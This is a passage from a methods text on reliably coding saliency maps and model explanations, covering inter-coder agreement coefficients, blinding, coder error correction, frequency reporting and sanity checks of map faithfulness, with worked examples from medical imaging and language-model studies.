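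Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes/no code, the estimate is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of all answers that are yes. This is at most 0.5 and shrinks as the answers become more lopsided, while kappa's estimate grows.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes / both no / split | 40 / 40 / 20 | 78 / 2 / 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
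| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases. Their agreement on that question was 0.411 by kappa but 0.846 by AC1.

AC1 is risky for coding heatmaps, although Zec and colleagues recommend it when one answer dominates. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that AC1 can be positive even when coders answer independently, as long as both favour the same answer. By their formula, two coders who each said yes to a random 88% of the maps would be expected to score about 0.73, barely below the 0.75 in the lopsided set.

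Menzner and Leidner say the coefficients measure different things. They advise choosing the main one in advance and reporting at least one other with it. They also recommend looking at agreement on yes and agreement on no separately. In the lopsided set, 89% of the yes answers had a matching yes from the other coder, but only 17% of the no answers had a matching no. None of the coefficients shows that the low agreement was on the no answers.

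Percent agreement can also be misleadingly high when a codebook allows several codes per map. Suppose two coders each apply one of twelve codes to a map, and they choose different codes. They disagree completely about what the map shows, but if we count each code as a yes/no decision, they agree on ten of the twelve, or 83%, because neither used the other ten. Adding irrelevant codes to the codebook would raise the figure further.

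An overall coefficient can also hide poor agreement on a single code. Menzner and Leidner show that an alpha computed over such yes/no decisions is in effect a weighted average of the coefficients for each code, in which rare codes count least. A code that applies to 2% of maps has about a thirteenth of the weight of one that applies to half of them. Coders could constantly disagree about a rare code such as "highlights the scanner label" and hardly change the overall coefficient, so researchers should report agreement for each code.

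Many papers describe the coefficient with a word. On the usual scale, by Landis and Koch, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch themselves described the scale as "clearly arbitrary", as McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) note in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*. Krippendorff sets a stricter standard for his alpha, which should be at least 0.800, or 0.667 where tentative conclusions are acceptable. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, the Landis and Koch labels do not apply to AC1, because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values.

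### Before and after discussion

All these formulas assume that the coders worked separately. Virginia Tech's *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, a teaching page on research methods, makes this the condition for reporting any coefficient. Coders who build a codebook by talking through each case cannot use those cases to compute kappa. They need to set aside new cases and code them separately before discussing them.

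*Reflective Computing* (2026), which scores published computer systems on a set of dimensions, is a careful example. The author developed the dimensions and was the first coder. The second coder had no part in developing them and received only the finished codebook and a shuffled list of the systems. The reliability figures come only from that first round. If the codebook had depended on ideas its author never wrote down, the second coder's scores would probably have shown it.

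Discussing disagreements afterwards is still useful. The two radiologists might find that they disagreed on 20 maps because one of them counted the tissue around the lesion as part of it. They would then clarify the rule and resolve those 20 cases, which would probably improve the final codes. But coders can report that "we resolved all disagreements" even if the junior coder gave way each time, so the statement doesn't show whether a third radiologist with the same codebook would produce the same codes.

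McDonald and colleagues combined these steps when deciding which conference papers used qualitative methods. Two of them first coded 30 papers with no disagreement. They then coded another 70 separately, disagreed on seven, and calculated a kappa of 0.849. After that, they resolved the seven disagreements and divided the remaining papers between them.

It is also common for one author to code everything and another to check the result. The checker can catch slips, such as a code entered on the wrong row. But a checker who sees "lesion" beside a borderline map only has to decide whether that code is defensible. Either answer is probably defensible on many of the 20 maps where our two radiologists disagreed, so a checker might have accepted nearly all of the first coder's answers. The paper could then have reported almost perfect agreement, even though the two radiologists' codes for the same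 maps gave a kappa of 0.05.

### What the coders should not know

Coders can work separately and still be influenced by the same information. Suppose that on 20 of the scans the colour lies half on the lesion and half on the scanner label. The model got ten of these right and ten wrong, and both radiologists know which. They may well code the ten errors as "label" and the ten correct cases as "lesion", since that would explain the outcomes. They would then agree perfectly on these maps. The study would also report that the model makes mistakes when it uses the label, but this finding would come entirely from the coders knowing which cases the model got wrong.

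Blinding removes this kind of information. Coders can't adjust a code to fit the outcome if they don't know whether the prediction was correct, and they can't favour the model or attribution method they expect to be better if they don't know which one produced the map. Hiding the prediction itself matters most with experts, because they can often work out the correct answer from the image. The pathologists in the blood-cell study described earlier did not have the correct answers, but a specialist who sees both the cell and the model's prediction can usually guess whether the prediction is right.

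Some codes make full blinding impossible. To say that a language model "underweighted relevant tokens", coders must know which token it wrongly chose. In such cases they can at least record where the colour is first, and learn the prediction only when they have to interpret the colour.

Blinding coders to the results may lower their agreement, because it removes a shared reason for choosing the same code. A kappa of 0.6 from blinded coders can therefore be better evidence about the maps than a kappa of 0.8 from coders who knew the results.

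### Agreement with a model

A high kappa in a paper can measure agreement between experts and the model rather than between coders. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise tissue in microscope images of stomach and bowel cancer (*A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*). Three pathologists, each with more than ten years of experience, reviewed 100 images along with Grad-CAM heatmaps and the model's outlines of the tissue. They marked each image "consistent" or "inconsistent", depending on whether the model's focus matched the structures they would use themselves. On average they answered "consistent" 86.4% of the time. Feng, Yang and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 between the pathologists and the model, which they call substantial agreement.

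Cohen's kappa needs two sets of ratings of the same images, but the model did not rate any images as consistent or inconsistent. Treating it as answering "consistent" every time, since its own focus is under review, would give a kappa of zero, as would any rater who never varies. The 0.79 must therefore come from some other comparison, which the main text does not describe.

The article gives no kappa between the pathologists, but we can estimate one from its report that about 12% of images had pairwise disagreements. If this means that the three pathologists were not unanimous on 12 of the 100 images, kappa is about 0.66. If it means that an average pair disagreed on 12% of images, kappa is about 0.49. Both estimates are lower than 0.79. The disagreements were mostly on images with blurred tumour edges or overlapping tissue types, where a second opinion on the heatmap would also be most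 useful.

Feng and colleagues describe the review as blind but don't say what information was kept from the pathologists, who did see the model's outlines. Even a perfect score would have shown only that three experts found the heatmaps plausible. Feng and colleagues take the 86.4% as a sign that the model's "decision logic" matches the reasoning of experienced pathologists, but that conclusion would require the heatmaps to be faithful.

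### Whether to report agreement at all

Many qualitative researchers never calculate an agreement coefficient, and some object to doing so on principle. McDonald and colleagues examined 251 papers that described a qualitative analysis, all from two conferences on how people use computers. About 55% mentioned some way of reaching agreement, but only 32 papers (12.7%) reported a measure of agreement.

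Their article gives arguments for and against calculating an agreement coefficient. A coefficient is useful when several people divide the coding between them, when others may want to reuse the codebook, or when a researcher may be seeing what they hoped to see. They consider the argument for one especially strong when the findings depend on counts, such as the share of the data in which a topic appears. This applies to findings reported as a percentage of heatmaps.

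One argument against requiring a measure of agreement is that codes are often only a step towards a theory. The founding texts of grounded theory treat codes this way, and so do not require an agreement coefficient. Pressure to agree can also lead coders to choose the reading that is easiest to agree on over a subtle or unpopular one. Interpretivists hold that researchers partly create the meaning they find in their data, so in their view two coders who disagree may both have noticed something real. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software students who rely on AI, takes this view. It had one coder, and it says that a second analyst would have produced a different account, though not necessarily a better or worse one.

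Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) follow both traditions in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*. They studied 1,786 proposed changes to open-source software that the projects' maintainers had dismissed as low-quality AI output. For six factual questions, such as who closed the proposal, they report kappas between 0.90 and 1.0. They do not report agreement for the open coding of the maintainers' reasons, explaining that "we treat disagreements as information rather than noise". Instead, they reconciled their codes in group discussions and published their notes on the disagreements.

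Yet they also publish a count for every code. Maintainers gave "preposterous modifications" as a reason 122 times, "inconsistent changes" 49 times and "low-quality contribution" 36 times. These codes have similar definitions. For example, a change is "inconsistent" if the maintainer understands it but finds that its parts don't fit together, and "preposterous" if it makes no sense to the maintainer. Another team could easily divide changes between these two codes differently and get different totals. If disagreement between coders is informative, the table should show some of it next to the counts.

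McDonald has since criticised mixing the two traditions. McDonald and Seberger (*Performing Rigor*, 2026) looked at 919 publications that cite the 2019 article and found papers that combine a commitment to interpretation with an expectation of coding, agreement and validation. They object to what they call "pseudo-quantitative coding practices" and want researchers to show how they reached their understanding.

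With heatmaps, much of the dispute over measuring agreement can be settled by asking what a code describes. Whether the colour covers the scanner label can be measured. If two coders disagree about it, at least one has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and readers should know how often this happened. A code like "too diffuse" depends on how a pathologist works. Two pathologists who disagree about it may have different needs, and a paper that merges their views into one code loses that difference. But if the paper then reports that 8% of comments were "too diffuse", the argument for measuring agreement applies again, because the paper is now counting.

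McDonald and colleagues make an exception for yes/no coding, which they say is likely to need only one coder. They did not measure agreement when they coded whether a paper mentioned a given practice. That is reasonable for spotting a term in a text, but it does not suit heatmaps. To answer a yes/no question such as "Is the colour mainly on the lesion?", the coder has to decide where a blurred patch ends and where the lesion begins.

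### Experts judging machine-made labels

Researchers now also use language models to write labels and ask people to judge them. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such labels for a language model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that a separate program extracts from the model. Words about mathematics might activate one feature, for instance. Three other language models, called explainers, each described what activated a feature. The researchers built a tool that shows these descriptions beside example texts that activated the feature, and highlights phrases on which the explainers agree.

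Three interpretability experts used the tool to sort features into five categories. "Well-Explained" meant the descriptions fitted the examples. "Noisy Activation" meant the examples had no common pattern. The other categories covered descriptions that missed a pattern in the wording, descriptions that missed the context, and pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily.

The kappas between the experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were about the border between "Well-Explained" and "Noisy Activation". This border is hard to draw because a person who looks at a mixed set of examples for long enough can often find something in common among them. The kappas may also rest on few cases, because only 33 features received a final label by hand from more than one expert, or about 20 per pair of experts.

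A program then learned from each expert's choices and labelled the rest of the 16,384 features, which made small differences between the experts much larger. One expert had put three features in the category for missed wording by hand, and the program raised the total to 70. For another expert, it raised the total from six to 1,187.

The study also shows how seeing a consensus first can mislead a coder. One expert habitually read the explainers' shared phrases before the examples. For one feature the shared phrase was "missing". The expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and marked the explanation as needing revision. The expert later noticed that the examples expressed the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the label to "Well-Explained". The expert reversed two more labels in this way. The other two experts formed their own idea from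 the examples first, and Kim and colleagues saw no such reversals from them.

Three reversals by one person are weak evidence about how common the problem is, but they show that anchoring can take an unexpected form. The expert took the wording of the consensus too literally and rejected a correct description, rather than simply accepting the consensus. A second coder who sees the first coder's label before the heatmap could make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues recommend that tools show the evidence first and use the consensus only as a check.

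Combining the experts' labels also improved their macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each category equal weight. The experts scored between 0.37 and 0.41 individually and 0.62 together. Most of the gain came from replacing the program's labels with ones made by hand. Where experts had labelled the same feature, majority voting changed 21 labels and corrected only nine more than it made wrong. One author made the final decision on which labels were correct after reading a language model's reasons for its own labels. The combined labels may therefore be closer to that author's view of the categories without being closer to the truth about the features.

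### How coders can agree on a wrong code

Kim and colleagues warn that the explainers may agree because they have the same biases, and human coders may agree for the same reason. Two radiologists from the same department may both have learned to treat a bright rim around a nodule as a warning sign. When a heatmap colours the rim, both write "attends to the malignant margin". Their kappa could be 1.0 even if the model is responding to the sharp change in brightness there and would respond in the same way to the edge of a rib.

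Shared expectations can have the same effect without shared training. If both coders have heard that models of this type often rely on scanner labels, a faint patch near the letters is enough for both to code the map as showing reliance on the label. Coders also differ in how readily they see patterns, and two who see them easily may agree on patterns that are not there.

Coders can agree with each other and still be wrong if the display misleads them all. If the colour threshold is just above the scanner label's score, even careful, blinded coders will all miss the label and write "lesion only". Two radiologists in the muscle study seem to have taken the colour for healthy tissue. As coders, they might have agreed closely on codes that meant the opposite of what the researchers intended.

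A second coder with a different background, such as an engineer who knows how scanners mark their images, is less likely to share the radiologists' habits, though kappa may be lower as a result. The engineer still sees the same colours as the radiologists, so to find errors caused by the display, the coders have to change the threshold or the colour scale and code some of the maps again.

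## Turning codes into frequencies

Papers usually report the results of coding as a percentage, such as "60% of maps highlight the background". That statement can mean several things, even if every code is right.

### What a percentage of maps counts

"Highlight" may mean that some of a map's colour is on the background, or that most of it is. In a set of 100 maps, 60 might have some colour there, but only 15 might have more than half of their colour there.

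A code's frequency also depends on whether the unit counted is the patch or the map. Suppose three out of ten maps each have six small patches on the background, and the other seven each have one patch on the lesion. The background has 18 of the 25 patches (72%) but appears in only 30% of the maps.

If a map can have several codes, the percentages can add up to more than 100, and a map counted under "background" may have far more colour on the lesion than on the background. If each map gets only one code, a rule that favours "lesion" lowers the figure for "background", even though the maps are the same.

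The denominator can make an even bigger difference. The radiologist found the scanner-label code on 31 of 100 maps. Suppose the model was wrong on 20 of those scans, and 16 of the 20 have the code:

| What the percentage describes | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All maps that have the code | 31 of 100 | 31% |
| Wrong predictions that have the code | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Correct predictions that have the code | 15 of 80 | 19% |
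| Maps with the code on which the model was wrong | 16 of 31 | 52% |

A paper could accurately report any of these figures. The 31% also depends on the sample, in which 20% of the predictions were wrong. If the model is wrong on only 2% of scans in everyday use, weighting the rates for wrong and correct predictions to match lowers the overall figure to about 20%.

Leaving out cases has a similar effect. If the radiologist drops the 38 of 100 maps coded "no clue", a code that applies to 31 of the remaining maps rises from 31% to 50%. Cases can also drop out before coding starts, as most failures did in Tan and colleagues' study of language models.

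### Diabetes in whole-body scans

Dietz, Machann and colleagues (2021) made a fairly careful count of this kind for a network that detects diabetes, in *Detection of diabetes from whole-body MRI using deep learning*. They started with 2,555 scans of 1,080 people, most of whom were at raised risk of type 2 diabetes but had no diagnosis. They trained networks to predict eight traits from the scan alone: sex, age, body mass index (BMI), insulin sensitivity, long-term blood sugar and three versions of a diabetes label. Given one scan from a person with diabetes and one from a person without, the diabetes network scored the first higher about 87% of the time.

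The researchers made the heatmaps by multiplying each gradient by its input value. Three hospital physicians with experience in medical imaging looked at 100 maps for each trait and matched the highlighted areas to a preset list of body regions. They did not know whose scan they were viewing or which trait the map was for. They agreed 76% of the time, and the researchers averaged their results.

The deep lower abdomen appeared in 89% of the diabetes maps, the upper legs in 66%, and the arms and the neck in 51% each. The upper chest, including the breasts, was the most common region in the maps for sex (73%).

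Dietz and colleagues conclude that fat deep in the lower abdomen was the most critical region for detecting diabetes. But their percentages measure how often a region was coloured, not how much it contributed. The four figures for diabetes add up to 257%, so the average map was coloured in at least two and a half regions. The count also does not separate faint patches from strong ones.

They also trained networks on images cropped to the abdomen, and these networks were only slightly worse at detecting diabetes. This shows that the abdomen contains most of the useful information, although a network trained only on abdomens may use that information differently from the original network.

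The meaning of "diabetes map" is also unclear. Each map shows only what raised the score of the correct label, so the map of a healthy person shows evidence against diabetes. The article does not report how many of the 100 maps came from people with diabetes, or how many of the predictions were correct. The 89% may therefore mix signs of the disease with signs of its absence.

The 76% agreement is hard to interpret without a figure for each region. Two physicians who each marked the deep lower abdomen on a random 89% of maps would agree on it about 80% of the time. If they each marked the neck on a random 51% of maps, they would agree on it about half the time. Averaging can also hide disagreement, since the 51% for the neck could come from three physicians who each marked about half the maps, or from one who marked 95% and two who marked 29%.

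The list of regions existed before anyone looked at a map, so this was not open coding. Having the list in advance let the physicians check every map for every region, with no codes added too late to be applied to the early maps. It also let the researchers compare the eight traits directly.

In open coding, a physician might have used labels that are not body regions, such as "follows the outline of the body", "only on one side" or "colour where the person moved". With a list of regions, colour along the edge of the thigh just counts as "upper legs". A short open pilot, like the one for the handwritten digits, could have added such labels to the list before the count began.

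### The error from a small sample

Suppose coders find the background highlighted in 30 of 50 maps. Another 50 maps from the same model would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the rate is because of this variation. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook formula for such intervals relies on an approximation that works well only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper about tests of language models, shows that the resulting intervals contain the true rate less often than they should when there are few data points. One of the alternatives it considers is the Wilson interval, which is designed for yes/no data. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ maps, with $z = 1.96$ for 95%, it is

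$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 30 of 50 maps, the 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 72%, which is too wide to tell whether most maps highlight the background. For the radiologist's 31 of 100, the interval is 23% to 41%.

The choice of formula matters most for rare codes. If a code appears on 2 of 50 maps, the textbook interval starts below zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 1% to 13%. If the code never appears, the textbook interval is 0% to 0%, but 50 maps aren't enough to rule the code out. The Wilson interval in that case runs from 0% to 7%.

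Both formulas assume that the maps are independent. The diabetes scans averaged more than two per person, and two scans of the same person are likely to produce similar maps. In the extreme case, 50 maps might be 25 pairs of near-identical maps. The sample would then contain only 25 separate observations, and the interval around 60% would widen to 41%–77%.

### The error from miscoding

A wider interval does not account for coders' mistakes. Suppose 10% of maps have some property. The coders catch 80% of those maps but also wrongly give the code to 10% of the others. Out of 100 maps, they correctly code 8 of the 10 that have the property and wrongly code 9 of the 90 that don't. They report 17%, and more than half of the maps they coded do not have the property.

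In general, if the true rate is $\theta$, the coders catch a share $s$ of the true cases and wrongly code a share $f$ of the rest, the rate they report is on average

$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta) f$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula for language models that grade answers, and it applies equally to people who code heatmaps. With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, it gives:

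| True rate | 2% | 10% | 33% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 11% | 17% | 33% | 52% | 73% |

Coders with these error rates overestimate the frequency of rare properties, because false alarms outnumber misses when most maps lack the property. They underestimate the frequency of common properties, because misses then outnumber false alarms. Coding more maps makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

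Even excellent coders have trouble with very rare properties. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a violation that occurs in one item in a thousand. If the labeller wrongly flags one in a thousand of the harmless items, about half of its flags are false alarms.

If we know $s$ and $f$, we can work backwards to the true rate:

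$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

In the first example, $(0.17 - 0.10)/(0.80 - 0.10)$ gives back the true 10%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from medical testing. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies it to a program that looks for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The program flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. In a checked sample, it caught 82.5% of the flawed ones and correctly passed 94.2% of the sound ones, so the corrected rate was 26.5%. The paper attributes the small difference to the rarity of false alarms. But the program also missed more than a sixth of the flawed add-ons, and the two rates are close mainly because misses and false alarms nearly cancel out at this rate.

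The correction requires a set of maps whose true codes are known. A computer can measure some codes, such as "colour mainly on the scanner label". Codes such as "highlights something irrelevant" usually have no such measurement, so for them the correction can only show how one coder differs from another.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because $s$ and $f$ are estimates. Suppose the coders in the first example coded 100 maps, and we estimated their error rates from 50 maps with the property and 50 without. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% interval of 0% to about 25% around the corrected 10%.

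The denominator $s - f$ measures how well coders separate maps with the property from maps without it. When it is small, a small error in $f$ changes the result a lot. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that this is especially dangerous in comparisons, because a coder's error rates on one model may not apply to another. In a test on biology questions, a language model acting as judge had an $s - f$ of 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that made the wrong result look conclusive.

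The same could easily happen with heatmaps. Suppose two attribution methods each put colour on the scanner label in 20% of maps, but one produces blurrier maps. Coders catch 80% of the true cases with both methods. When there is no colour on the label, they wrongly report it in 10% of the sharp maps and 25% of the blurry ones. They therefore report colour on the label in 24% of the sharp maps and 36% of the blurry ones. Correcting both figures with the error rates from the sharp maps gives 20% and 37%, which widens the gap even though the true rates are equal. The error rates have to be estimated separately for each method, from a sample of its own maps.

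### Comparing a code with how common the thing is

A body region can appear often just because it is common or large, like the word "if" in the software engineers' highlighted lines. In the diabetes study, the upper legs appeared in 66% of the maps for diabetes, but also in 61% of those for sex, 64% for BMI and 70% for insulin sensitivity. The legs seem to be highlighted whatever the network is predicting, perhaps because they are large and contain a lot of fat, which is bright in this kind of scan. The method multiplies by brightness, so bright areas tend to score highly. We therefore learn more from comparing traits than from the 66% alone.

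In text and program code, we can count exactly how often each kind of token occurs. In *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022) studied CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two language models for code. The models wrote short descriptions of functions, corrected faulty code and translated Java into C#. The researchers sorted the input tokens into seven types, such as function names, input variables and language keywords, and added up the attention each type received. More than half of all tokens were punctuation, constants and other leftovers, which they grouped as "Others".

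They then divided each total by the number of tokens of that type and scaled the results to add up to 100%. When CodeBERT described Java functions, the function's name scored 39.4% and "Others" 7.5%. Multiplying these scores by the number of tokens reverses their order. "Others" received roughly 47% of the total attention and the function's name about 7%, although names made up less than 2% of the tokens.

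Both pairs of figures are right. A single name token receives far more attention than a single bracket, but there are so many brackets and other leftover tokens that together they receive much more. The researchers defend their choice of types by saying that few important tokens are left in "Others". That is true per token, but the group as a whole receives nearly half of the attention. Dividing by size also doesn't remove other differences between the types. For instance, the function's name is always near the start of the input, and it may receive more attention just because of its position.

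The same study shows a good way to go from reading cases to counting. The researchers read 100 random failures on tasks that should have been easy and wrote down the patterns they noticed. They then measured those patterns in the whole test set and compared the failures with all the other cases. For translation, the counts mostly showed the opposite of one impression from the reading, which was that the models do badly on long, complicated code. Functions with fewer than 20 tokens made up about half of these translation failures but only a very small part of the data.

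Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, designed CodeQ to sort tokens into categories automatically and summarise thousands of explanations at once. For each token that a model writes, CodeQ starts with no context and repeatedly adds the earlier token that most raises the probability of the written one, until it has a small set that is enough for the model to predict that token. A parser then assigns the tokens in this set to categories such as loops, conditions and punctuation, which the researchers developed partly through open coding.

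The researchers tried it on a small model that completes Python code. In one set of prompts, "structural" tokens appeared in the explanations about 69,000 times per run and loop tokens 261 times. They conclude that the model relies more on shallow syntax than on the logic of the program. But the counts are not divided by how often each category occurs in the prompts, and most code has far more structural tokens than loops. (The paper's text gives other totals, 1.19 million and 1,700, and does not explain the difference.) The ranking also reverses when the categories are compared by the median probability attached to a token, which is 0.092 for loop tokens and 0.064 for structural tokens, so the model may rely heavily on loops when they are present.

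Khati and colleagues also asked 37 researchers and students to mark the tokens they thought were responsible for a model's output, then compared these with CodeQ's tokens using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for a second model that writes software tests. Two lists of ten tokens have a similarity of 0.05 if they share one token and 0.11 if they share two, so the overlap for code completion was very small.

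The low similarity figures may also partly reflect how many tokens each side listed. If a participant marks three tokens and CodeQ lists thirty, the similarity cannot exceed 0.1 even if all three match. The figures also measure the plausibility of CodeQ's explanations, not their faithfulness.

### When a case fits more than one code

When one case shows several things but the count allows only one code, the rule for choosing between codes can affect a percentage more than anything in the data. Beesetty (2026) found this in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, a study of how language models fail at mathematics. The study coded written solutions, not saliency maps, but the same problem arises with any material counted this way.

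Twelve language models attempted word problems in eleven languages. Another language model, the "inspector", looked separately for evidence of three kinds of failure in each solution. Two of these kinds proved hard to separate. In "Compositional Collapse", the model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In "Reasoning Drift", the early steps are right and a later mistake makes the rest wrong. The third kind was a badly formatted answer, and a fourth category covered the remaining failures. A simple program then gave each failure one label, checking for Collapse first and stopping at the first match.

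Under this procedure, Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. But 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift. When Beesetty checked for Drift first, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders, the share of failures coded as Collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

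The top of that range, 76.4%, counts every failure with any evidence of Collapse, because Collapse is checked first. The bottom, 26.4%, counts only failures with no evidence for another category, because Collapse is checked last. A paper that reports only one of these figures should say which failures it counts.

Beesetty then had native speakers of the eleven languages judge 179 solutions to test whether they identified the same failures as the inspector. They agreed with the inspector almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but barely better than chance on whether a wrong answer was a case of Collapse (kappa 0.093). The inspector labeled 66% of these cases as Collapse, while the native speakers labeled 37%.

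One might conclude that the category is too vague to use. To check, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language judge the same 142 wrong answers. Leaving out 21 that the second group called unclear, the two people agreed with a kappa of 0.659, so people could apply the category fairly consistently. (All of them had read the same example in the instructions, which may have led them to the same narrow interpretation.)

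The main cause was the inspector's instructions. Its definition covered parts of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the definition given to people covered only parts it had noticed. The inspector also had no example to follow and had to search every solution for every kind of failure, which may encourage finding something. When the same model received the instructions written for people, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the same cases. Beesetty did not test which difference in the instructions mattered most.

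Some of the apparent failures came from the test itself. In one problem, a character's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese versions leave out the spots, which changes the correct answer from 89% to 11%. Models that gave 11% had correctly solved the problem they were given, but the answer key still had 89%. In 32 solutions to this and a similar problem, the inspector found Collapse 27 times, while the two groups of people found it 4 and 8 times. Over the whole sample, the inspector reported Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group, but the ratio drops to 1.17 without the round of questions that contained these problems.

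The study is small, covering only eight underlying types of problem, and its author was one of the reviewers. The 50% overlap and the kappas come from these categories and instructions, so they are not estimates for heatmaps. But coders face the same question when a heatmap has colour on both the lesion and the scanner label as when a solution has both Collapse and Drift.

The specimen codebook for the chest scans has such an order, allowing "spread out" only if neither "lesion" nor "label or object" applies. If a map's colour fills two fifths of the scan and just over half of that colour is on a large implanted device, the map is coded "label or object". It would be coded "spread out" if that code came first. To find out how much the order matters, the radiologist can record every code that fits each map, report how many maps fit more than one, and recalculate the percentages with the codes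 in a different order.

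## From a code to a claim about the model's reasoning

Suppose the radiologist's count is right, and 31 of the 100 heatmaps do have most of their colour on the scanner label. This is still only a fact about heatmaps. To conclude that the model goes by the label in about a third of cases, the radiologist also has to accept four premises:

1. The map is faithful to the model, so the label really did affect the tumour score on those scans.
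2. The display conveys the map correctly to the coder, so the region that looks most important has the highest scores.
3. The code names the property the model responds to, and not another property of the same region. The label consists of letters, but it is also bright and sits in a corner.
4. Being highlighted means being used in the way the code says. The model treats the label as a sign of a tumour, and does not use it for something else, such as correcting for differences between scanners.

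Each premise can fail while the other three hold. High agreement between coders does not rule this out.

### Whether the map is faithful to the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and redrew the map. If the map hardly changes, it cannot have depended on anything the network learned. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. If a method's maps look the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the method cannot be explaining how the images relate to their correct labels.

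Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. This version of the gradient method produces crisp, attractive maps by dropping negative values on the way back through the network. The maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

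The result for integrated gradients should worry coders most. Once the top layers were randomised, the positive and negative scores were unrelated to the original ones. But on a map that shows only the size of the scores, the outline of a bird was still visible after several more rounds of randomisation. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the image can remain visible in the map whatever the network does. A coder would probably have written "follows the outline of the bird" for both the trained network and the partly random one.

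Later work found problems with the test itself. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, so the correct map could be much the same before and after training. They therefore built tasks in which the correct map had to change. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted both halves for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one.

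Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in how the test compares maps. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor very small. The test counts low similarity as success, so noise gets an excellent score. Randomising only the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both times. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and compared the effect on the output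 with the scores, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients.

Both critiques accept that a map has to depend on the model to explain it. They show that a method can fail the test for other reasons, and that passing it is weak evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the test for a new image classifier. It finds that the maps change a lot under randomisation and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and a map can do that and still highlight the wrong regions.

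A map may also depend on the model a little and on the picture a lot. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the data by adding a translucent watermark to some of the photographs, and trained networks on each version. The table gives the chance that a network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat:

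| Watermark in the training images | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 92% | 79% | 86% |
| On half of each | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| None | 85% | 87% | 90% |

The networks in the first row clearly used the watermark as a sign of a dog, since they did much worse once the watermark no longer indicated one. Nothing in training would have led the networks in the second row to treat it as a sign of either animal.

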